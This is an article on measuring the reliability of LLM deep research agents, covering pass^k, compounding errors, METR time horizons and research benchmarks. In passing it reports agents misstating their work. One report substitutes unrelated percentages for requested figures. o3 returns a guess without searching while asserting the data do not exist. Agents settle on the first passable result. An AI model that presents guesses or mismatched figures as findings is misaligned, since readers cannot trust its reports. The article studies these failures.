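# How Reliably Large Language Models Carry Out Complex Research Tasks, and How to Test Them

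## What deep research systems do and what reliability means

A deep research system is a large language model that uses a search engine and other tools to investigate a question over many steps, then writes up the findings with sources. The user types a request, waits a few minutes or longer, and gets a report of several pages or, for a narrow question, a short answer. Typical requests are a market survey, a literature review, or a search for one obscure paper. The system is a kind of agent, meaning a language model that chooses and carries out actions with tools in a loop until it determines that the task is done.

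Anyone who relies on such a system's reports needs to know how often it does a given piece of research to a stated standard, not just whether it can.

### One question through the loop

*Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI's launch post for its deep research system, includes part of the log of a real run. The system was answering a question from GAIA, a public set of test questions for AI assistants. It had to find the one conference paper published by the journal *Scientific Reports* in 2012 that does not mention plasmons (collective oscillations of electrons) or plasmonics, and name the nano-compound that paper studies.

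The agent first needs a plan. *Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), describes plans that split a question into independent parts, plans in which each step depends on the previous result, and plans that branch and prune. The GAIA question calls for step-by-step planning, because the agent has to find the papers before it can rule out those on plasmonics. The log opens with a guess that the compound may be silver or graphene and a search for "Scientific Reports 2012 nanoparticle".

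The agent then searches and reads. The log records a stray lead about nanoparticles in food caramels and then a useful one, a conference paper called "2D quasiperiodic plasmonic crystals". The journal's page apparently does not load properly, so the agent looks for a cached copy. After four tool calls it has four candidate papers, and it rules out some of them because they mention plasmonics.

The agent makes fifteen more calls after this, although the search already looks nearly finished. It connects the papers to a 2012 meeting of the European Materials Research Society, tries a laboratory's news archive, has trouble opening pages again, and widens and then narrows the search. OpenAI cuts the log off to protect the benchmark's answer, and by then the agent has made nine searches and ten page visits in total.

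Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the logs of deep research agents in *Explore Before Committing* and found a common failure. The agent finds several plausible directions early on, follows one before comparing them, and then makes further calls that reinforce the choice. In successful runs, the agent tied vague exploration to concrete candidates and changed direction when a path looked weak. A search method based on this finding raised Qwen3.5-122B's score from 46.7 to 60.0 on one of four benchmarks.

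The last step is writing the answer. The GAIA question needs only a word or two, but for a full report the agent has to choose a structure and match claims to sources. In another log from OpenAI's post, about how gases dissolve in glassy polymers, the agent proposes sections, picks four of its numbered sources to rely on, and chooses symbols for the equations.

*Time to REFLECT* (2026), a Yale University and IBM study of automatic grading, represents a run as a triple (q, τ, y) of the question, the trajectory and the final answer. The trajectory is the full record of the work, a sequence of steps that each contain reasoning, a tool call and the tool's response. Each step draws on the whole history before it, so an early mistake stays in the material that later steps use, and errors can compound. In *Seer* (2026), the agent either calls tools or submits an answer in each round. The run ends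 when the agent submits or the budget runs out, and nobody else confirms that the evidence was sufficient.

*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) separates steps that bring in outside evidence (searching and reading) from steps that produce the agent's own intermediate work (planning, analysing and synthesising). The distinction matters for auditing a trajectory because an auditor can check a retrieved passage against its source page but can't check an inference that way.

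The scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an agent tests the model and scaffold together. The same model may therefore score higher or lower with a different scaffold.

### What counts as deep research

It is tempting to define deep research by its output, the long report. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Deep Research*, reject that and define it by the search behind the output. On their definition a query counts as deep research if it meets two conditions:

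- Answering it requires processing a large number of information units, where a unit is roughly a paragraph. Their typical threshold is 20 units, reached through at least 10 search queries.
- At least one of the subtasks (finding the units, processing them, or combining them) requires non-trivial reasoning. As a rough test, an expert who does not already know the answer would need more than ten minutes with ordinary tools.

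Research tasks can be hard at different stages. Someone looking for a material with certain measured properties struggles to find the right search terms. When compiling a list of recent films that meet several criteria, the hard part is checking each film, since the films are easy to find. A survey of open language models from American companies is hard mainly at the end, when the writer has to compare figures from many searches.

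Ordinary question answering with search does much less than deep research. In the standard form, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software fetches passages and then the model answers from them, in a fixed sequence. "Multi-hop" questions, which require combining facts from several places, typically involve three to five units. A request for the list of papers accepted at one conference also doesn't meet the definition of deep research, because it takes no real reasoning.

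Whether a task meets the definition also depends on what is already on the web. Java and colleagues give the example of finding all Oscar-winning films adapted from books by women. This looks like research, but it no longer counts once somebody publishes the list online. A test built from such questions can therefore become easier even if the systems being tested don't change.

Ten minutes of expert time is a low threshold, and the definition covers only gathering and synthesizing existing information. Shi and colleagues place that work in the first two phases of a longer progression: agentic search, which returns short answers, and integrated research, which returns reports. Their third phase, the "full-stack AI scientist", adds hypotheses and experiments. Good results on search therefore don't show how well a system would handle an experiment.

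### From a separate product to a general model

Google launched a deep research product in late 2024. OpenAI's Deep Research followed on 2 February 2025, and Perplexity and xAI's Grok had versions soon after. Deep Research used a version of OpenAI's o3 model trained on hard browsing and reasoning tasks by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Each Deep Research query took 5 to 30 minutes.

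At that point deep research meant a specialised model with its own menu entry, but it has since become less specialised. In April 2026, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced Google agents that run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general model. Users can edit the research plan before the run starts, and the Max version uses extra computation for searching and refining. *ChatGPT for your most ambitious work* (OpenAI, 2026) introduces an agent that runs on the general model GPT-5.6 and does research as one part of its work. It gathers information across a user's apps, produces documents and spreadsheets, and can work on a project for hours.

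Chatbots still offer deep research as a separate mode. TWiT.tv's *Is AI Deep Research Worth the Wait?*, a programme from October 2026, put one question to the research modes of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, with ordinary ChatGPT web search as the control. The models behind these modes have changed but the names have not, so a finding about "Deep Research" from spring 2025 concerns a different system from the one with that name today.

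### Capability and reliability

Language models produce their output partly by chance, so the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. One measure of performance over repeated runs, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It became standard in code generation, where automatic tests can pick out a working program from the failed attempts. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced a stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

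If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Reliability is how often a system meets the standard over repeated runs and varied tasks, whereas capability is whether it can do the task at all. For example, if a system has a 90% chance of success on each of eight independent runs, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%, but the chance that it succeeds every time is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

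Pass@k overstates how reliable a system is for research. A programmer can run tests on eight candidate programs and keep the one that works, but a reader with eight reports, one of them right, still has to find out which one it is.

The independence assumption is also doubtful. In tests by Yao and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single attempts at retail tasks, and on all eight attempts for about 25% of the tasks. If every attempt at every task had the same 61% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 2%. It was higher because GPT-4o could do some tasks nearly every time and others hardly ever. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when a shared factor raises or lowers the chance of success across runs, pass^k is at least as high as the average success rate raised to the power k, and usually higher. The table shows how much reliability can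 differ between two systems with the same 90% average.

| Number of runs | All succeed, if failures are random | At least one succeeds, if failures are random | Either measure, if the same tenth of tasks always fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 73% | 99.9% | 90% |
| 8 | 43% | over 99.99% | 90% |

Users of the system whose failures are random can often detect them by running a task again, because the answers will disagree. Rerunning doesn't reveal the other system's failures, which are fixed, so it can give the same wrong answer eight times.

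Measuring any of this takes a fair number of repeated runs. If an evaluator runs a task n times and sees c successes, the unbiased estimate of pass^k for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. A true success rate of 90% implies a pass^8 of 43%, but nine successes in ten runs give an estimate of 9/45, or 20%, and ten successes give 100%. Because estimates from a single task are this noisy, evaluators have to average over many tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that related work often reports only pass@1, the success rate on a first attempt, and too often from a single run.

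*RE-TRAC* (2026) reports that existing deep research models score much higher on pass@k than on pass@1, and attributes this more to limited exploration in a single trajectory than to a lack of reasoning ability. That is plausible, though on questions with short answers, extra attempts also give a model more chances to make a lucky guess.

Papers define reliability differently. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats capability as average success on a single run and reliability as success on every repeated run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a broader definition from aviation and nuclear engineering. They ask whether an agent behaves the same way when rerun, copes with a rephrased instruction or a failed tool, signals when it is likely to be wrong, and limits the damage when it is. Their score for consistent outcomes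 is (2p − 1)² for a task with success rate p. An agent that always fails gets a perfect score, so the measure can supplement a success rate but not replace it. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026.

### Why a fluent report is hard to check

All these formulas depend on judging whether a run succeeded. That is easy for the GAIA question. For a report, evaluators usually write a rubric, a list of specific criteria such as "gives the market's size with a source". They often then use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to apply the rubric. However, in *Time to REFLECT*, even the best judges scored below 55% overall at detecting planted faults.

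The standard matters most when somebody makes an autonomy claim, a claim that a system can complete a stated kind of work to a stated standard without human help. OpenAI came close to making such a claim at launch, when it promised reports "at the level of a research analyst". That phrase gives a rough standard but doesn't specify which of an analyst's tasks it covers or how often the system reaches that level.

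A reader without specialist knowledge will struggle to judge such a promise from the report alone. Checking the citations means opening dozens of sources. Gaps are even harder to notice, because the report doesn't show which searches the agent failed to run. Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), who presented their benchmark at the International Conference on Learning Representations, reported that OpenAI's system issued 66% of the searches needed for a complete answer, Perplexity's 52% and Google's 47%. The reader can't rely on the report's tone either. OpenAI acknowledged at launch that its system could struggle to tell authoritative information from rumour and often failed to convey uncertainty accurately.

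The showcase report in the launch post has a problem of this kind. The user asks, among other things, what percentage of people in each of twenty countries want to learn another language. GPT-4o's answer without deep research is that such percentages "are not readily available". The deep research report fills in every row. For Germany it gives the 86% of Europeans who say that everyone should speak at least one foreign language, which is a different question put to a different population. France and Italy get the same 86%, and South Korea gets the share of teenagers who are learning English. The cells disclose what the numbers measure, so a patient reader can catch the substitution, but the recommendations below still treat the column as evidence of demand for a translation app.

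Readers need no special training to spot that. But the central equation for gas mixtures in the report on glassy polymers could contain a wrong term, and most readers would miss it. Anthropic notes that even experts may disagree on whether a synthesis is comprehensive, and that the right answer shifts as the sources change. In an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most frequent concern about AI was unreliability, including the work of verifying what it produces.

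## Why competence at single steps may not carry over to long tasks

The agent in OpenAI's GAIA example made nineteen tool calls to find an answer of a word or two, and a full report can take many more. An agent that gets almost every step right may still not get most whole tasks right. Simple arithmetic shows why, although it rests on assumptions that often don't hold for real agents.

### The simplest model

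Suppose a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent and that any error ruins the task. The agent then completes the task with probability p^n. With p = 98% and n = 50, that gives

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36.

So an agent that averages one error every fifty steps fails nearly two thirds of fifty-step tasks. The formula is the same as for pass^k, except that k counts the steps of one task instead of repeated runs.

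Turned round, it gives the longest task that an agent completes at a chosen success rate s. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write this length as

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 | 11 | 3 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 10 |
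| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 51 |

Halving the error rate doubles the length of task that a model completes half the time. Raising p from 99% to 99.5%, for example, increases that length from about 69 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues see this as grounds for optimism, because a model that improves only from 99% to 99.5% on a test of short questions may appear to stagnate while the tasks it can finish get twice as long.

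The table also shows that an agent can handle only much shorter tasks when it must succeed reliably. The agent with 99% accuracy per step completes 69-step tasks half the time, but it reaches 95% success only on tasks of about five steps or fewer.

### Where the assumptions fail

Errors tend to cluster because some tasks are hard for an agent all the way through. If an agent never errs on half of its tasks and gets 96% of steps right on the other half, its average accuracy per step is 98%. It completes 56% of fifty-step tasks, compared with the 36% that the formula predicts, but only 13% of those in the harder half. The formula therefore underestimates the agent's average completion rate while overestimating its rate on the tasks that don't suit it.

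Steps also differ in how much they matter. A wrong date in an aside does little damage to a market survey, but a wrong definition of the market at the start spoils everything after it. Zhou and colleagues' finding about agents that commit early to one of several plausible directions concerns this kind of damaging error. An average over all steps gives the choice of direction the same weight as opening a web page.

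The assumption that errors are final matters most, because an agent that repairs its errors well can make up for mediocre accuracy at single steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and notices and fixes a share r of its errors, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). At 98% accuracy per step, an agent that repairs half its errors completes 61% of fifty-step tasks, and one that repairs nine tenths completes about 90%.

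How often an agent repairs its own errors depends on the kind of work. A programming agent often gets an error message when its code is wrong. A research agent that misreads a table usually gets no signal, and the sentence it then writes looks no different from a correct one. Repair rates measured in programming therefore probably don't carry over to research.

### An experiment on execution alone

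Sinha and colleagues tested whether models fail at long tasks even when they are given the plan and the knowledge they need. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter English words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied the knowledge, so the model only had to carry out the steps.

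The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Under the simple model, that would imply an accuracy of roughly 95% per step or worse, which doesn't fit a nearly perfect first step. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

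The models might have done worse because the text grew longer or because their earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

Even when the record contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of inserted errors rose, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They hypothesize that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and that a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

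The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier turns contained no errors, but they also became less accurate as the number of earlier errors rose.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect. With "thinking" mode on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. The models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. Deleting old turns also helped models that don't reason first, but asking them to check their own answers helped only partly.

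This is good news for deep research systems, which generally run on reasoning models, but it may not fully apply to them. A model adding numbers can ignore its earlier answers and look at the new words, whereas a research agent has to build on its earlier findings and may need to use a wrong note from step 5 at step 40. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning on GAIA and two other tests in which agents act in simulated settings.

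The last experiment measured how many words a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025.

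Difficulty carrying out a known procedure is therefore no longer a good explanation for most failures of leading models. But the experiment tested only this kind of execution, with one right answer at each step and a plan that was always clear. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### METR's time horizons

Nobody can say how many steps a real task has. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do, instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure and reported that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

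A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. The suite METR used in early 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scored the results. METR timed paid professionals attempting the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that there were typically about four human attempts per task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks because it had no valid measurement.

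The agent then tries each task several times, six in METR's current procedure. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success p to the human time t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t).

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. α reflects the agent's ability, and β reflects how much its odds drop each time the task doubles in length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is found the same way.

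Horizons have grown quickly. Nguyen and Fithian put GPT-4's at 4 minutes. GPT-5's, in August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. By then, few of the test tasks were long enough to measure horizons precisely. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

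On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The doubling time in METR's original study was seven months.

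The trend is more certain than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the earlier analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR (2026) reported that correcting for noise in the task lengths might instead lower the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

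The choice of tasks matters more than either correction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, a similar analysis of a set of machine-learning tasks, estimates a time horizon of 14.5 hours for GPT-5, six times METR's figure, and about 38 hours for Opus 4.6.

It is easy to read too much into a horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which it posts its measurements, warns against several misreadings:

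- A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.
- The human times come from people new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often be quicker.
- A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, and neither does hunting for facts in a ten-million-word text, because many people could share that work.

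The reading in a deep research task, such as two hundred web pages, can take a person days, but much of it can be split up, so a long time horizon on software tasks doesn't show whether a model can do it well. The sequential part of research, where each finding changes what to look for next, is closer to what METR measures.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's data with OpenAI's internal records of research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long. That factor is rough because Naam estimated METR's horizons from a general index of benchmark scores, but estimation error alone is unlikely to explain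 so large a gap.

### Is the failure rate constant?

The simple model predicts how success should fall with length, and METR's data offer a way to test it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Statisticians call such a chance per unit of time a hazard rate. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

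S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

This formula has the same form as p^n, with minutes in place of steps. Radioactive decay follows the same law, so the horizon h is the agent's half-life. The agent succeeds a quarter of the time on a task twice as long as h, and an eighth of the time on one three times as long. The web version, Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, suggests that one might expect this because a task may consist of a series of steps, and failing any of them can end the attempt.

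The same formula gives horizons for other success rates. Setting S(t) to 80% gives t = h × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For GPT-5 that would be 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes, less than a fifth of the 50% horizon (METR's report, quoted in tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*).

Ord has since changed his mind. In Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he concludes that the hazard probably falls with length, so that agents do better than his first model predicts on tasks beyond their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones. The revision replaces the constant rate with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times:

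S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ).

With κ = 1 this is the constant-hazard model, and with κ below 1 the hazard declines. *The Half-Life Tax*, an interactive page on the cost of agents, reports κ values of about 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and 0.37 for people. It also reports that larger models have a lower failure rate but the same shape of curve.

We can work out what each curve predicts from GPT-5's two published horizons, which imply κ ≈ 0.67 for the Weibull curve and β ≈ 0.56 for METR's.

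| Human time for the task | Constant hazard | Declining hazard | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 98% | 93% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |

Both models give a 50% success rate at the 50% horizon by construction, but their predictions differ for short tasks, where a user most needs to know the failure rate. Someone who delegates five-minute tasks would see about one failure in 40 under a constant hazard, and about one in 14 under a declining one. The comparison is a little less clear because, as METR notes, noise in the task lengths would bias the 80% horizon downwards, which would make the hazard appear to decline more than it does.

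A declining hazard can appear even if an agent doesn't become more reliable as it works through a task. This happens if each task has its own constant failure rate and some tasks suit the agent better than others. The unsuitable tasks then produce most of the early failures, and almost all the successes on very long tasks come from the suitable ones. The data can't show whether the agent becomes more reliable during a run, because they compare different tasks of different lengths and don't follow individual runs over time.

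METR's results for GPT-5 favour this explanation. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on fewer than 2% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also call the assumption that runs are independent "certainly wrong", although they add that METR's curves may still be sound.

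So a declining hazard across tasks is compatible with Sinha and colleagues' finding that models became less accurate over the course of a run when they didn't reason first.

The time a task takes humans is also an imperfect measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how hard tasks of each length are for AI, and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A constant risk of failure per minute could not produce this plateau.

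### Easy questions, asked again and again

All three curves in the table approach 100% as tasks get shorter. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which Google DeepMind released on 24 November, tests whether real models do the same. It puts 544 elementary questions to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

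The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, the objects or the layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model does well on the main measure, family pass^4, only if it succeeds consistently across a family.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt and succeeded at least once in every family, but their average on family pass^4 was 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models had a gap of 80 percentage points between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently.

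The simple model predicts a drop of about this size for the leading models, since four independent attempts at 97% each all succeed 89% of the time. The result confirms that these models still fail a few per cent of the time on questions most people find trivial, but it doesn't reveal a new kind of weakness.

The exam's design limits what its results show about research. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts, so the scores overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. The exam also gives models no tools and asks for a single reply. Of the wrong answers, 73% were on visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text. On this evidence, users have more reason to worry about a research agent that reads charts than about one that reads prose.

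### Choosing what to investigate

In every model so far, the steps of a task are given. Sinha and colleagues supplied the plan, and METR's older tasks came with instructions and a scoring program. A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, which leads to drop and when the evidence is sufficient. An agent can carry out each step correctly and still fail because it chose the wrong steps, and no value of p captures this kind of failure. OpenAI's table of language learners, with its mismatched percentages, is an example. The fault lay in treating the figures as answers to the user's question, so copying them accurately could not have fixed the table.

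METR's November update includes tasks that call for this kind of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

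Training may explain part of the difference. Reinforcement learning has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer immediately. It is harder to use for teaching models to choose a research direction, because a good choice is hard to define and its results may take a long time to appear.

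## Tests with short answers that can be checked

A research task can take hours and still end in an answer of a word or two, as OpenAI's GAIA example did. Such answers are easy to grade, because a grader only has to compare them with a key rather than judge a report. Writing the questions is harder. If a question takes hours to research, its author would normally have to spend those hours too, and might still get the answer wrong.

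### Questions written backwards

BrowseComp, a test that OpenAI released in April 2025, avoids this problem because its question writers started from the answers. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes the procedure. A question writer picks a person, place or thing, collects properties that together fit nothing else, and asks what has all of them. One of the 1,266 questions asks for a short-lived 1990s television series with one actor who was born in Tennessee, another who had immigrated from the Caribbean, and a third whose father had worked in law enforcement for more than three decades.

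Many series match one of these clues, so a single search is unlikely to find the right one. But looking up a candidate's cast takes only a few minutes. The method's weakness is that the writer can't easily rule out another series that also fits all the clues.

The writers also kept only questions that another person could not solve within ten minutes, and that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research got wrong. This selection partly explains the low scores at launch. Most of the systems that OpenAI tested scored under 10%, and the best, which used specialised methods and a lot of computation, scored about 50%. Allabadi and colleagues tried a sample of 60 questions on research products from Anthropic and Google, and on an open-source agent that ran one search and opened the top result. None of these systems answered any question correctly. After the researchers changed the open-source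 agent to split each question into parts and search repeatedly, it answered six correctly.

Scores on BrowseComp have since passed 90%. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, which gives each score a sampling error of about 0.8 points, so it can no longer rank these three models. All three also score far higher than people. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company Xiaohongshu had human annotators try BrowseComp questions using only web search. The annotators solved 30%, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up.

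*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a test of 466 questions. People answered 92% of them correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) by October 2025 was 64.8%, from Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public questions. With a different scaffold and without the high reasoning setting, the same model scored 57.6% and cost two and a half times as much.

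### Scoring the claims behind an answer

LiveDRBench, the benchmark that Java and colleagues built on their definition of deep research, includes tasks whose answers are lists. Unlike a one-word answer, a list can show whether an agent found everything it should have. Many of the benchmark's 100 tasks are inversions of existing ones. For example, an older test has a model read a physics paper and report the measured properties of a material, whereas in LiveDRBench the model is given the properties (such as a direct band gap of 3.37 electronvolts) and must find the material and the paper. Other tasks involve finding every animated film that meets several criteria, or the flight on which an airliner abandoned an unusually high number of landing attempts.

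Java and colleagues treat each item in the answer as a claim and its supporting details as sub-claims. A wrong claim scores 0, and a correct claim scores the share of its sub-claims that are also correct. An agent that names the right material but cites a paper that doesn't exist therefore scores 0, which prevents it from scoring well by remembering answers.

Precision is the average score of the claims the agent returned, and recall is their total score divided by the number of claims in the key. The final score, F1, combines them:

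F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the answer key lists ten films and the agent returns eight, six of which are correct, its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 0.67.

When LiveDRBench launched in August 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research scored highest, with an F1 of 0.55. Across systems and categories, scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.72. Broader searching was associated with better results. OpenAI's system averaged 64 independent queries, compared with 25 for Perplexity's and 24 for Google's. The top score was still 0.55 when Java and colleagues presented the work in 2026, but they had tested only systems from 2025, so the published results provide little evidence of how systems from late 2026 perform.

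### Research on a stored copy of the web

BrowseComp and LiveDRBench send agents to the live web, so two agents tested a year apart may see different pages. FutureSearch, a company that does AI-based research for clients, built a test in which the pages stay the same. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 89 tasks, about 40% of which came from client work. One task is to find the number of medical device recalls in a certain class, another is to find the original source of a statistic about phishing, and a third is to estimate the probability that a typical ChatGPT query uses at least ten times as much energy as a Google search.

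The scoring varies with the task. When an agent has to find a number, the number must be right, an excerpt must support it, and the source must be at least as reliable as the one in the answer key. For the ChatGPT claim, the score depends on how close the agent's probability is to a human analyst's. This answer key is less certain, because a very good agent could lose points for judging the evidence better than the analyst did.

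Agents search the stored web through a system called RetroSearch. It runs each query on live Google search, then looks up the resulting pages in its own collection and other archives. It drops any page it has no copy of, writes new snippets from the stored text, and returns the list in Google's format. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.51 on the live web and 0.46 on the stored one, and models ranked in broadly similar order on both.

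That 0.51 was the best score at launch. Bosse and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 0.8, because some answers depend on judgment and the scoring is imperfect. FutureSearch's current leaderboard, dated 10 June 2026, covers 169 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 leads with 0.553, compared with 0.452 for o3. The later Opus 4.8 scored 0.502, though with 169 tasks the gap between it and Opus 4.6 may be partly chance. The leaderboard does not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.

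Progress has been much slower on FutureSearch's tasks than on BrowseComp, where Opus 4.6 scores about 84%. Effort explains some of the difference, since FutureSearch gives agents a short prompt and a simple scaffold, and Opus 4.6 spent an estimated three minutes per task. The tasks also differ in whether an agent can tell when it has finished. It can check an answer to a BrowseComp question against all the clues, but it has no such check when asked for the most reliable figure available.

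Bosse and colleagues read the logs of 2025 models and found agents stopping at the first passable result. In one run, o3 accepted a poor version of a statistic although a much better source was second in its search results and the task asked for the best one. In another, it returned a guess without searching, along with a statement that the data did not exist.

In a comparison of commercial products, ChatGPT with o3 and ordinary web search scored higher than OpenAI's Deep Research. Bosse and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT with o3 tended to check its answers before finishing. They ran each product only once per task, so the result is weak evidence about which product was better, but it does suggest that longer reports aren't necessarily more accurate.

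### What a high score shows

To answer nine in ten BrowseComp questions, an agent must be persistent enough to try many searches, discard candidate answers and keep track of several conditions at once. The simple agent that opened one page answered no questions, which shows how much the score depends on persistence.

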